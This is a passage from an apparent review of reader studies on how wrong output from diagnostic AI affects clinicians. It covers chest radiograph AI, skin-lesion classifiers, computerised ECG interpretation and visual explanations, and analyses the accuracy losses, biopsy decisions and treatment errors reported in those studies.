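A chest radiograph AI often displays a probability for each finding, which can be wrong by a little or a lot. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed readings of cases from 324 patients, in which 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings with and without seeing the AI's estimates. The researchers measured each error as the distance from a reference probability on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, if the reference probability of a collapsed lung were 5 and the AI estimated 90, the AI's error would be 85 points. A radiologist who estimated 10 alone but 25 after seeing the AI's estimate would have gone from an error of 5 points to one of 20.

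| AI's error | Average change in the radiologists' error with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 smaller |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 larger |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 larger |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 larger |
| Over 80 | 16.8 larger |

Larger AI errors pulled radiologists further from the truth, even though the largest errors ought to be the easiest to spot. Radiologists did resist most of the pull, since their average shift of 16.8 points was at most about a fifth of the AI's own error. But the average doesn't show who resisted. It would be the same if every radiologist moved a fifth of the way toward the AI's figure or if one in five adopted that figure and the rest ignored it, and the second possibility is much worse for patients.

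The AI was off by more than 80 points in only 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 in which it was within 20 points of the reference. Added up, the small improvements outweigh the damage from the largest errors by about 19 to 1. That ratio overstates the AI's benefit, because an improvement of 0.7 points will almost never change what a doctor does, while a shift of 17 points may. The pattern was reversed for consolidation and bacterial pneumonia.

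The direction of the AI's error mattered as well as its size. When the AI's estimate was 20 to 40 points too high, the radiologists' error grew by 2.9 points. When it was 20 to 40 points too low, their error shrank by 2.7 points. This difference may arise partly because the two kinds of error occur on different images. An AI can't underestimate a probability by 30 points unless the reference is at least 30, so large underestimates exclude images on which a finding is clearly absent, and large overestimates exclude those on which it is clearly present. An estimate that is too low can also help a radiologist whose own estimate was too high. Yu and colleagues warn against reading a psychological mechanism into these results for much the same reason. The results also don't show that an AI that misses disease is safe, because the averages cover 15 findings, most of which are absent in most patients.

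### Radiologists and other physicians

Only Gaube and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison of the two groups when the advice was wrong. The accuracy figures in the table are calculated from the published contrasts and the shares of physicians who rejected the wrong advice twice, once or never.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
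| Accuracy with wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| All eight cases correct | 13% | 4% |
| Four or fewer correct | 3% | 28% |

The other physicians were 12 to 15 points less accurate than radiologists with either kind of advice, though the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was similar in the two groups (40 and 38 points). They were also worse at telling good advice from bad. On the seven-point scale, radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. Radiologists gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from AI, but the label had no significant effect on the other physicians' ratings.

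A patient whose radiograph comes with wrong advice is therefore safer with a radiologist. But this doesn't show that wrong advice lowers the other physicians' accuracy more than the radiologists'. Suppose that radiologists working alone would have been right about 75% of these cases and the other physicians about 50%. Wrong advice would then have lowered the radiologists' accuracy by 25 points and the others' by 12. With different unaided figures, the other physicians could have lost more. Right advice may also help the other physicians more. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that, in a later experiment by Gaube's group, AI advice with annotations on the image significantly improved such physicians' accuracy.

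Specialists can still be misled by wrong AI advice. All the participants in the Rhode Island, Seoul and Munich studies were radiologists or radiology residents. Morton's *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* reports that expertise made no significant difference to readers' accuracy with AI in the Seoul study. In another experiment, which included radiologists and other physicians, accuracy was only about 25% when the AI gave wrong advice, even though it explained its answers (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*).

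More evidence is most needed on emergency physicians, because they may treat a patient before a radiologist can correct them. The 2026 paper *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested whether an AI alert changed their decisions about pneumothorax (air around the lung). In subtle cases, the alert led physicians to order a CT scan for about two-thirds of the pneumothoraces they had at first missed. That is a large benefit, but it also means these physicians readily act on an alert about something they can't see themselves. The researchers showed them only correct AI output, so nobody knows how many would have ordered a scan, or put in a chest drain, after a false alert.

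## Wrong AI classifications of skin lesions

A clinician assessing a skin lesion doesn't have to search for it, so wrong output does harm by changing what the clinician thinks it is. The software often gives more than one diagnosis and may list a probability for each, such as 70% for a mole, 20% for melanoma and 10% for a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth.

A wrong output is harder to define when the AI gives a list of diagnoses with probabilities. If the lesion in this example is a melanoma, the leading diagnosis is wrong, but the 20% probability for melanoma still gives the clinician a reason to worry, while a 1% probability would not. A study that scores only the leading diagnosis counts both outputs as the same error.

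### Falsified probabilities

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) first tested which form of output helps readers most. They trained a neural network to sort dermatoscope images of pigmented lesions into seven categories, three malignant and four benign. It classified 80.3% of the test images correctly. Online, 302 readers from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, diagnosed batches of 28 images, each first without support and then with one of four kinds of support.

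| Support shown | Effect on accuracy | Mean time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities for all seven categories | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human readers choosing each category | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

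A reader can't determine which of seven categories is right from a single probability of malignancy, although it might help them decide whether to biopsy. Readers took much longer to use the similar images and consulted them less as the test went on.

A second experiment, with 155 readers, used only the seven probabilities. Each test had 17 images, and the researchers falsified the probabilities for two of them. Where the network had favoured the correct diagnosis, they switched the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis came first. The median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with ordinary output and fell by 6.3 points with falsified output. The readers had diagnosed the same images alone just beforehand, so the 6.3-point fall is a conditional accuracy loss and does not reflect differences in difficulty between images.

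Like other sham output, the falsified probabilities could have done more or less harm than real errors. Most of the altered images were ones the network could classify, so they were probably fairly easy, and clinicians would probably have diagnosed more of them correctly without the false output. But a random wrong diagnosis is often too implausible to mislead. Few dermatologists would accept that an ordinary mole is a growth of blood vessels, whereas a real system is more likely to confuse lesions that look alike.

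The 6.3-point drop in accuracy also combines harmless errors with dangerous ones. Mistaking one benign growth for another lowered accuracy as much as mistaking a cancer for a benign one. For a malignant lesion, four of the six possible wrong diagnoses were benign, so about two-thirds of the falsified AI outputs for cancers would have been falsely reassuring.

Experience made some difference to how readers used the ordinary output. Those with less than a year of dermatoscopy changed 26.0% of their first diagnoses, and those with more than ten years changed 14.7%. The least experienced tended to accept contradictory output even when they had been confident. Experts resisted better, but when they disagreed with the software's leading diagnosis, they still changed 29.8% of the answers they had been confident about. (The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly a reader answered.)

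Tschandl and colleagues plot the results for the falsified AI output in five bands of experience, without giving figures for each band. They conclude that readers in every band, including experts, could become less accurate than they were unaided. The plot covers 63 readers with less than a year's experience but only 14 with more than ten years, so it is weak evidence on whether experts lose less accuracy.

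### When a probability changes a reader's mind

In the first experiment, when readers changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the category the software ranked first. Those who kept a different answer had usually chosen the category it ranked second or third. Readers also changed more often when the software gave its leading diagnosis a much higher probability than their own.

A reader with the correct diagnosis is therefore probably most likely to switch to a wrong one when the software gives the correct diagnosis almost no probability. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't control the size of the gap. Large gaps may have occurred mostly on easy images, where a reader who disagreed with the software had made an obvious mistake and was right to change.

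When readers who saw only a probability of malignancy switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis, Tschandl and colleagues reported that they did so at an average cut-off below 25%, rather than at 50%. This caution gives some protection against an output that is wrong but uncertain, but none against one that displays a 2% risk for a malignant lesion.

### One suggested disease and a much smaller loss

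*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested software that suggested a single disease. Its main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians, who looked at photographs of rashes and other inflamed-looking skin conditions. The physicians typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood, then saw the software's suggestion if it differed from theirs. They could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. One version of the software correctly diagnosed 47% of the images. The researchers corrected many of its errors to create a second version that was 84% accurate.

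When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by 1.2 percentage points in both specialties. Neither fall was statistically significant, but accuracy could not have risen under this design, because a physician who saw a wrong suggestion could only keep the leading diagnosis or replace it with a wrong one. The loss therefore consists entirely of correct diagnoses that physicians gave up, without the noise that re-reading cases adds to crossover studies.

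The physicians also had few correct answers to lose. Working alone on the eight main diseases, dermatologists ranked the correct diagnosis first in 27% of cases and primary care physicians in 13%. If their unaided accuracy was the same on the images with wrong suggestions, dermatologists lost about 4% of their correct leading diagnoses and primary care physicians about 9%. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, a drop of 6.3 points from an accuracy of about 64% would be a loss of roughly 10%. By this rough comparison, the primary care physicians were hardly more resistant to wrong output than Tschandl's readers.

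Answering alone first can't explain the dermatologists' smaller loss, because readers did so in both experiments. Their training may have helped, as may the option to add the suggestion to their list without giving up their own diagnosis, whereas Tschandl's readers had to choose one category. Groh and colleagues also revealed the correct diagnosis after every image, so physicians soon learned that the software made mistakes.

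The 1.2-point difference in accuracy leaves out some of the harm. When a physician's three diagnoses and the AI's suggestion were all wrong, dermatologists made the suggestion their leading diagnosis in 10% of cases and primary care physicians did so in 14%. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't change accuracy, but it may lead to a riskier treatment for the patient.

Groh and colleagues don't break down the effect of wrong suggestions by skin tone. They report that, without AI, dermatologists and primary care physicians were both less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The 47% version widened this gap by 5 points for primary care physicians, although the software was about equally accurate on both skin tones. The gap did not widen significantly for dermatologists.

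Wrong suggestions can explain only a small part of those 5 points. About a third of the images showed dark skin. Even if the whole 1.2-point loss had occurred on those images, accuracy would have dropped by just under 4 points on the dark-skin images with wrong suggestions. The software was wrong on about 42% of dark-skin images of the main diseases, so accuracy across all of them would have dropped by about 1.6 points. Most of the widening must have come from primary care physicians gaining less from correct suggestions on dark skin, perhaps because they were less able to recognise when a suggestion was correct.

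### Trainees with patients in front of them

A doctor in a clinic can touch the lesion and ask how long it has been there, which might make wrong AI output easier to reject. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (Han et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial at a South Korean hospital with 576 patients who had a lesion that they or a doctor suspected was cancer. Four dermatology residents and four trainees from outside dermatology examined the patients, 295 with AI and 281 without it.

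With AI, the trainees' leading diagnosis was right for 53.9% of patients, compared with 43.8% without it. But when the algorithm's top three diagnoses were all wrong, the trainees' accuracy fell by 12.2%. Kim's doctoral thesis, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis* (2022), describes the same trial with slightly different figures. In the thesis, this happened for about 27% of the AI group, or some 80 patients, so the fall would mean about ten fewer correct diagnoses.

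This loss is larger than in either online experiment, even though the trainees could examine the patients. One likely reason is their inexperience. Another is that Han and colleagues counted only cases in which the algorithm's top three diagnoses did not include the correct one. A trainee whose diagnosis was correct would therefore have seen it ranked fourth or fifth, or not listed at all, and Tschandl's readers seldom kept a diagnosis ranked that low.

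*Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same kind of trainees, gives a better idea of how often they gave up a correct diagnosis. The trainees diagnosed 144 patients, consulted the algorithm and could then revise their diagnoses. According to Kim's thesis, they changed 41 leading diagnoses, and 29 of the new ones were right and 12 wrong. The published percentages imply that the number of correct diagnoses rose from 67 to 84. For the net gain to be only 17, all 12 wrong revisions must have replaced a correct diagnosis, which means the trainees gave up 18% of their 67 correct diagnoses.

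Some of those changes might have happened without the algorithm. In a control group of 141 patients, trainees simply looked at the photographs again, and their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.8%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Few recent skin studies report accuracy separately for right and wrong output. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports that AI probabilities for seven categories raised 41 clinicians' accuracy from 69% to 80%. That average doesn't show what happened when the probabilities were wrong. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, hints at harm. AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% but lowered their specificity by 6.3%, so they suspected cancer in more benign lesions.

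In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 skin photographs each, with AI that was wrong on two or three of them. They analysed the wrong output separately and found that it had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Zewe's news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* accordingly reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

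The result doesn't justify that conclusion. Without AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, and they probably did even worse on the images the AI misclassified. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway loses no accuracy by accepting a wrong AI diagnosis. In the same project, 623 members of the public did an easier task, telling melanomas from moles. They were right 69.7% of the time without AI, and their accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points when they saw a wrong prediction without an explanation. Their lack of training may partly explain the drop, but they also had far more accuracy to lose than the physicians did.

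Xu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, and the students relied on the AI more. That comparison is better evidence that training helps, but one of its measures is flawed. People are classed as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still have about a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and so could easily be classed as deferential.

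### How a confident number can cancel a biopsy

Suppose a doctor examines a brown lesion with slightly uneven colour and puts the chance of melanoma at 15%, above the 10% at which the doctor orders a biopsy. The software then displays a 95% chance of a mole and a 2% chance of melanoma, but the lesion is a melanoma.

If the doctor moves towards the software's figure by 0.54 of the distance, the average weight of advice among general practitioners assessing cancer risk, the new estimate is:

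15 + 0.54 × (2 − 15) = 8%

This is below the threshold, so the doctor cancels the biopsy. If the software had displayed 65% for a mole and 12% for melanoma, its leading diagnosis would have been just as wrong, but the doctor's estimate would have fallen only to about 13% and the doctor would have done the biopsy. The doctor would also have done the biopsy after starting at 40%, because even the confident output would have lowered that estimate only to about 19%. The patients most at risk are those whose lesions seem just suspicious enough to justify a biopsy.

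*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 73% of dermatologists said that a benign AI result would not make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they suspected of being malignant. Doctors may act differently in practice. Tschandl and colleagues asked 11 physicians to reconsider lesions from their own clinic, without telling them that they had already treated these patients. After seeing the AI's probabilities, the physicians switched from excision to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions. Surgeons had already removed all of these lesions, so the new decisions affected no patients, and monitoring would have been the better choice for a benign lesion. But the switches show that AI probabilities can change the decision to operate, and a doctor who sees a low probability of malignancy can't tell whether the lesion really is benign.

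The way software calculates its percentages can make a wrong answer look certain. The network in Tschandl and colleagues' study gave each category a score and converted the scores with a function called softmax:

probability of a category = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all seven categories

The seven probabilities always add up to 100%, and a diagnosis that scores 4 points higher than another is rated about 55 times as probable. There is no "none of these" category, so when the network is given a kind of lesion it wasn't trained on, it still divides the 100% among the seven diagnoses and may assign nearly all of it to "mole". Such lesions are fairly common in practice. In the Korean trial, the algorithm hadn't been trained on 30 of the 83 conditions.

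Doctors who look only at the AI's top diagnosis can also be falsely reassured. McNulty (2026) reports that AI tested on realistic skin cases had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 and a specificity of 94% to 97%, which implies that it called about three in ten malignant lesions benign. Kim reports that in the Korean trial, the algorithm's top diagnosis identified 65.8% of the cancers. A malignancy score that added the probabilities of all the cancers, plus a fifth of the probabilities of precancerous conditions, identified 92.1% at its more sensitive setting.

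That setting lowered specificity from 90.3% to 61.9%. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a product that may label a lesion "melanoma" even when it assigns a 95% probability to a mole and 5% to melanoma. With such a label, the doctor in the example would have gone ahead with the biopsy, but doctors would also have biopsied many patients whose lesions were moles.

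## Wrong computer interpretations of electrocardiograms

ECG machines suggested diagnoses decades before software could classify moles. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted tracings from 180 patients whose true diagnoses were known from evidence other than the ECG. Their accuracy averaged 54% alone and 62% with the computer's report. The computer was right in 76% of cases, so the readers would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its diagnosis. Later researchers looked at the cases where the computer was wrong. Because these machines have long been in routine use, some of that research follows real patients through to the treatment they received.

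### How the programs reach a diagnosis

A rule-based program finds the waves in each heartbeat, measures their height and spacing, and compares the measurements with fixed criteria. Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG computer interpretation errors* calls this labelling abnormalities rather than interpreting them, and notes that the program can't compare the tracing with the patient's earlier ones.

The typical errors follow from this method. In atrial fibrillation, the heartbeat is irregular and the P wave, a small bump before each main spike, disappears. Early extra beats also make the rhythm irregular, and small P waves are easy to miss. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019), extra beats accounted for about half of the false diagnoses examined. In atrial flutter, the upper chambers beat fast but regularly,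 and the treatment to prevent strokes is the same as for fibrillation. Another common cause of error is artefact, electrical interference or movement that looks like a heart signal. On one tracing, a patient's moving left leg produced ripples that the program misclassified as flutter. Lead I, which records the signal between the two arms, showed no ripples, so a careful reader could have found the mistake.

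To detect a heart attack, the program relies heavily on the height of the ST segment. Inflammation around the heart or a harmless variation can raise the segment enough to cause a false alarm, and the program can miss a blocked artery that raises it only slightly. Pacemakers are also hard for programs to detect, according to EMOttawa's *Computer based ECG interpretation its use in the ED* (2021). A pacing pulse is so brief that noise filters can remove it, and the wide beats that follow may then look like a fault in the heart's own electrical conduction. Overall, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, found that about 39% of automatic readings were wrong in a group of 526 patients.

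Newer programs use neural networks instead of fixed criteria, so nobody can trace a mistake to a particular rule. For example, in *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network called MyoECG on 45,241 ECGs paired with MRI scans of the same hearts. They then trained it further to recognise cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, from a ten-second ECG alone.

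### Residents and family doctors

In *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995) gave 40 family physicians and general internists ten case descriptions with ECGs. Half of the physicians also received the computer's reports. Those with reports agreed more often with the patients' clinical diagnoses, especially in two cases where the report mentioned an uncommon diagnosis. They also spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each tracing.

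Two of the ten reports gave the wrong rhythm. Lindow and colleagues write that only 24% of physicians corrected one of them and 10% corrected the other, or roughly five and two physicians in a group of about 20. Physicians who saw the wrong reports were more likely to make the diagnoses in them than physicians who saw the same tracings without reports, so the reports misled some of them. However, the correction rates don't measure the accuracy loss, because some physicians would have misread the rhythm without a report.

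Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, measured both the gain and the loss. Thirty internal medicine residents interpreted 23 tracings, divided into two equally difficult sets. One group saw the computer's statements only on the first set and the other group only on the second. Two cardiologists judged which statements were right. Lindow and colleagues give the results:

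| Residents' accuracy | Computer right | Computer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without the statement | 53% | 57% |
| With the statement | 68% | 48% |
| Change | +15 points | −9 points |

The residents therefore gained more from a correct statement than they lost from a wrong one. On these figures, the program would have to be wrong on more than 60% of tracings for residents to do better without it. At the 39% error rate that Kraik and colleagues found, residents would still gain about 6 points overall. This estimate is rough because the two studies may not have counted errors in the same way and the 9-point loss comes from a small number of tracings.

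More surprisingly, the residents working alone did slightly better on the tracings the computer got wrong, whereas the lung pathologists did much worse on the cases their AI got wrong. A rule-based ECG program can fail because of things that would not confuse a person, such as the patient moving a leg.

Cardiologists may be less vulnerable to wrong interpretations. In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997) had 22 cardiologists read 80 ECGs each, in clinically matched pairs with and without the computer's interpretation. With the interpretation, they agreed better with the expert benchmark, took 28% less time and made no more false-positive diagnoses. However, the published averages don't separate right interpretations from wrong ones.

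### The same reading but a different treatment

A wrong computer interpretation can do harm even if it doesn't change how the clinician reads the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) showed 105 internal and emergency medicine residents one ECG with a short case history. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a computer interpretation that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, and the others had none.

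The wrong statement did not significantly change how residents interpreted the tracing (p = 0.62), so there was no detectable loss of diagnostic accuracy. But 30% of the residents who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through or around a blocked artery, compared with 10% of those who did not see it. Among residents who read the tracing as diagnostic of ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%. Seeing a computer interpretation that matched their own mistaken one may have made these residents more confident in recommending the procedure.

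Some residents may have acted on a finding they hadn't accepted. The percentages imply that at most 40% of the residents without a statement read the tracing as ischaemic. If the share was also 40% in the other group, those residents account for about 22 of the 30 percentage points. The other 8 would have come from residents who recommended the procedure without finding the tracing diagnostic. An unsure resident may decide that missing a blocked artery is worse than sending a patient for an unnecessary procedure. The experiment used only one ECG, though, and a less alarming false statement might not have had this effect.

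Experiments with wrong statements alone can't measure the gain from right ones, so the study gives only one side of the comparison.

### Cardiology fellows and other fellows

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest of these experiments, conducted in Brno, Czech Republic. Fifteen junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties interpreted the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals. In the first two phases, they worked once without a proposed diagnosis and once with a single proposal, in an order that varied between fellows. The researchers deliberately made half of the single proposals wrong. In the last phase, every ECG came with four proposals, one of them correct.

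Cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of the wrong single proposals and the others accepted 42.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups accepted nearly nine in ten of the right ones. In the statistical model, a fellow's odds of a correct answer were 1.40 times as high with no proposal, and 10.87 times as high with a right proposal, as with a wrong one. If a fellow alone would read a tracing correctly half the time, a wrong proposal would lower accuracy to about 42% and a right one would raise it to about 89%.

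Bond and colleagues' *Automation bias in medicine* (2018) appears to analyse the same 9,000 interpretations but seems to find a much larger loss. When the proposal was wrong, accuracy "dropped" by 43.20% for cardiology fellows and 58.95% for the others. These drops are hard to reconcile with a loss from unaided accuracy, because an odds ratio of 1.40 amounts to at most about 8 percentage points, whatever the starting accuracy. (The model also adjusts for the fellows' confidence, which wrong proposals affected, so the full loss could be a few points larger.) The figures fit much better if they compare accuracy with right and with wrong proposals. Most of the difference would then be the benefit of a right proposal rather than harm from a wrong one.

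A loss of around 8 points also means that fellows would probably have misread most of the tracings on which they accepted a wrong proposal even without seeing it. They were early in their training and had no information about the patients.

The fellows rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. When their answer was right, the averages were as follows.

| | No proposal | Right proposal | Wrong proposal |
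|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology fellows | 7.95 | 8.40 | 7.76 |
| Other fellows | 6.96 | 7.47 | 7.05 |

A conflicting proposal hardly affected the confidence of fellows who still reached the right answer. Even without a proposal, confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.21 for both cardiology and non-cardiology fellows. Wrong proposals lowered the correlation to 0.12 for cardiology fellows and 0.15 for the others. Bond and colleagues tried to predict whether an answer was right from the fellow's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Their best model predicted correctly 64.67% of the time, only 6.56% better than always guessing the more common outcome. A supervisor therefore couldn't rely on fellows' stated doubts to find the tracings that needed a second look.

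Fellows did well when given four proposed diagnoses, but the correct one was always among them, which a real program can't guarantee. Everyone also completed this phase last.

### False atrial fibrillation in real patients

Patients in hospitals and in primary care have been treated because computers wrongly reported atrial fibrillation. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, re-examined 2,298 ECGs on which a computer had reported atrial fibrillation. Lindow and colleagues re-examined one ECG from each adult who had a computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter at 31 Swedish health centres in the first half of 2016.

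| | Bogun and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong computer diagnoses | 442 of 2,298 ECGs (19%) | 89 of 988 ECGs (9%) |
| Error not corrected by the physician | 92 of 382 patients (24%) | 36 of 77 patients with a recorded reading (47%) |
| Wrongly given drugs, among the uncorrected | 39 of 92 (42%) | at least 12 of 36 (33%) |

The drugs included anticoagulants, which prevent strokes by making blood clot less easily but can cause serious bleeding. In Bogun and colleagues' study, 90 patients also had unnecessary tests, and 43 received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. That diagnosis is especially hard to remove from a patient's record because a later normal ECG doesn't rule it out.

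None of the 12 Swedish patients who wrongly received anticoagulants had a major bleed on record. This is only slightly reassuring, because at the rate Lindow and colleagues cite, 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, a group of 12 would be expected to have at most about one every two years. Five of the 12 later had their diagnosis corrected.

Half of the Swedish patients with a false diagnosis had come for a routine visit and only 3% because of palpitations, so the computer often raised a diagnosis that their symptoms gave no reason to suspect. Primary care physicians asked a cardiologist about nine of the misread ECGs, and the cardiologist corrected all nine readings. Lindow and colleagues suggest that clinics that manage anticoagulants have experts re-read the ECGs to catch such errors before many patients have taken the drugs for long.

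Neither study shows how many of these errors the computer caused, since some physicians would have misread the same tracings as atrial fibrillation without its interpretation. Both studies also started from tracings that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter, so they couldn't identify patients whose arrhythmia it had missed. Missed cases can leave patients without protection against stroke, but researchers can't detect them by counting wrong prescriptions.

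### Whether neural networks have changed the problem

Researchers have not yet used deep-learning tools to convincingly repeat the older experiments. In Ding and colleagues' study from November 2026, six cardiologists read 403 ECGs alone and then with MyoECG. Their mean sensitivity rose by 10.9 percentage points and their specificity by 5.6, or about 36 more correct answers per cardiologist. The published averages don't show how accurately the cardiologists read the tracings that MyoECG got wrong.

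Other experiments leave the same gap. OwnYourAI's *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation* summarises one in which 58 physicians' accuracy rose from 57% to between 70% and 78%, depending on how the support appeared on the screen, but the support was always correct. Tang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Multimodal Zero-Shot ECG Diagnosis via Structured Clinical Knowledge Alignment*, tested both correct and misleading hints, but on only two physicians. In *Painting the black box white* (2022), the advice was wrong on 30% of 20 ECGs, but the researchers simulated the AI, so the experiment can't show whether a real network's errors are more or less persuasive than an older program's.

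The editorial *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (2025) argues that a more accurate program might make clinicians less careful. The clinical studies of false atrial fibrillation don't settle this. Bogun and colleagues' program was wrong on 19% of tracings, and physicians corrected the error for 76% of the patients affected. The Swedish program was wrong on 9%, and physicians corrected 53% of its errors, which fits the argument. But in a hospital study by Bae and colleagues, cited by Lindow and colleagues, the program was also wrong on 9%, and physicians corrected 85% of the errors. Who reads the tracing probably matters more than a difference of this size in the program's accuracy.

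Clinicians still overrule automated ECG interpretations. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) found that physicians had changed about 30% of the automated statements on 159,630 ECGs, and that they made changes more often when the machine ran an older program. Newer programs may make fewer mistakes, or physicians may check them less, but the rate of changes alone isn't enough to tell which.

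Networks such as MyoECG also report conditions that a clinician can hardly see on an ECG. A physician who doubts a computer reading of atrial fibrillation can look for P waves, but the signs of early cardiomyopathy are often subtle and non-specific, so a cardiologist may need an ultrasound or MRI scan to check the network's result. The scan would probably reveal a false alarm, but the cardiologist might never order one after a false "normal".

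## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong output

A cardiologist who can't see early cardiomyopathy on an ECG might still judge a neural network's reason for reporting it. If the network relied on a stretch of tracing distorted by a loose electrode, the cardiologist could disregard the result without knowing whether the patient had the disease. The FDA has asked developers to make the logic of their software as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But an explanation might also make any answer more convincing, including a wrong one.

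Researchers have tested three main kinds of explanation: boxes or heatmaps on the image, comparison images that show a typical case of the suggested diagnosis, and written reasoning.

Explanations can help clinicians spot wrong AI answers only if they tend to look less convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 75% of cases, and its explanations look convincing for 90% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. An answer with an unconvincing explanation then has a 33% chance of being right, so the clinician has good reason to doubt it. If 85% of the wrong answers also came with convincing explanations, an answer with an unconvincing one would still have a 67% chance of being right, and the clinician would learn little from the explanation, however clear it was.

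Overall accuracy can't show whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong output, because an explanation that made them agree more with every answer, right or wrong, would also raise accuracy if the AI was usually right. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, although 20 of them did worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the gain from heatmaps was not significant.

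### Boxes and comparison images

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (RSNA, 2024) describes an experiment in which Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. They recruited 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician assessed eight chest radiographs with a simulated AI whose advice was wrong for two of them. For each case, they studied the radiograph and a short history, then opened the advice and accepted, modified or rejected it. To explain the advice, the AI showed one group a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and showed the other a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

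| | Box | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Mean time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Mean time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians who saw a box were 7.5 points more accurate when the advice was correct and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong, though the drop was not significant. A rough confidence interval for the effect under wrong advice, calculated from the published counts, runs from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so the experiment can't rule out that boxes do considerable harm when the advice is wrong.

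Physicians' accuracy depended much more on the particular mistake in the advice than on the kind of explanation. They still reached the right diagnosis 53% of the time when the advice gave congestion of the lung's blood vessels instead of pneumonia, but only 14% of the time when it gave a lung nodule instead of a broken rib.

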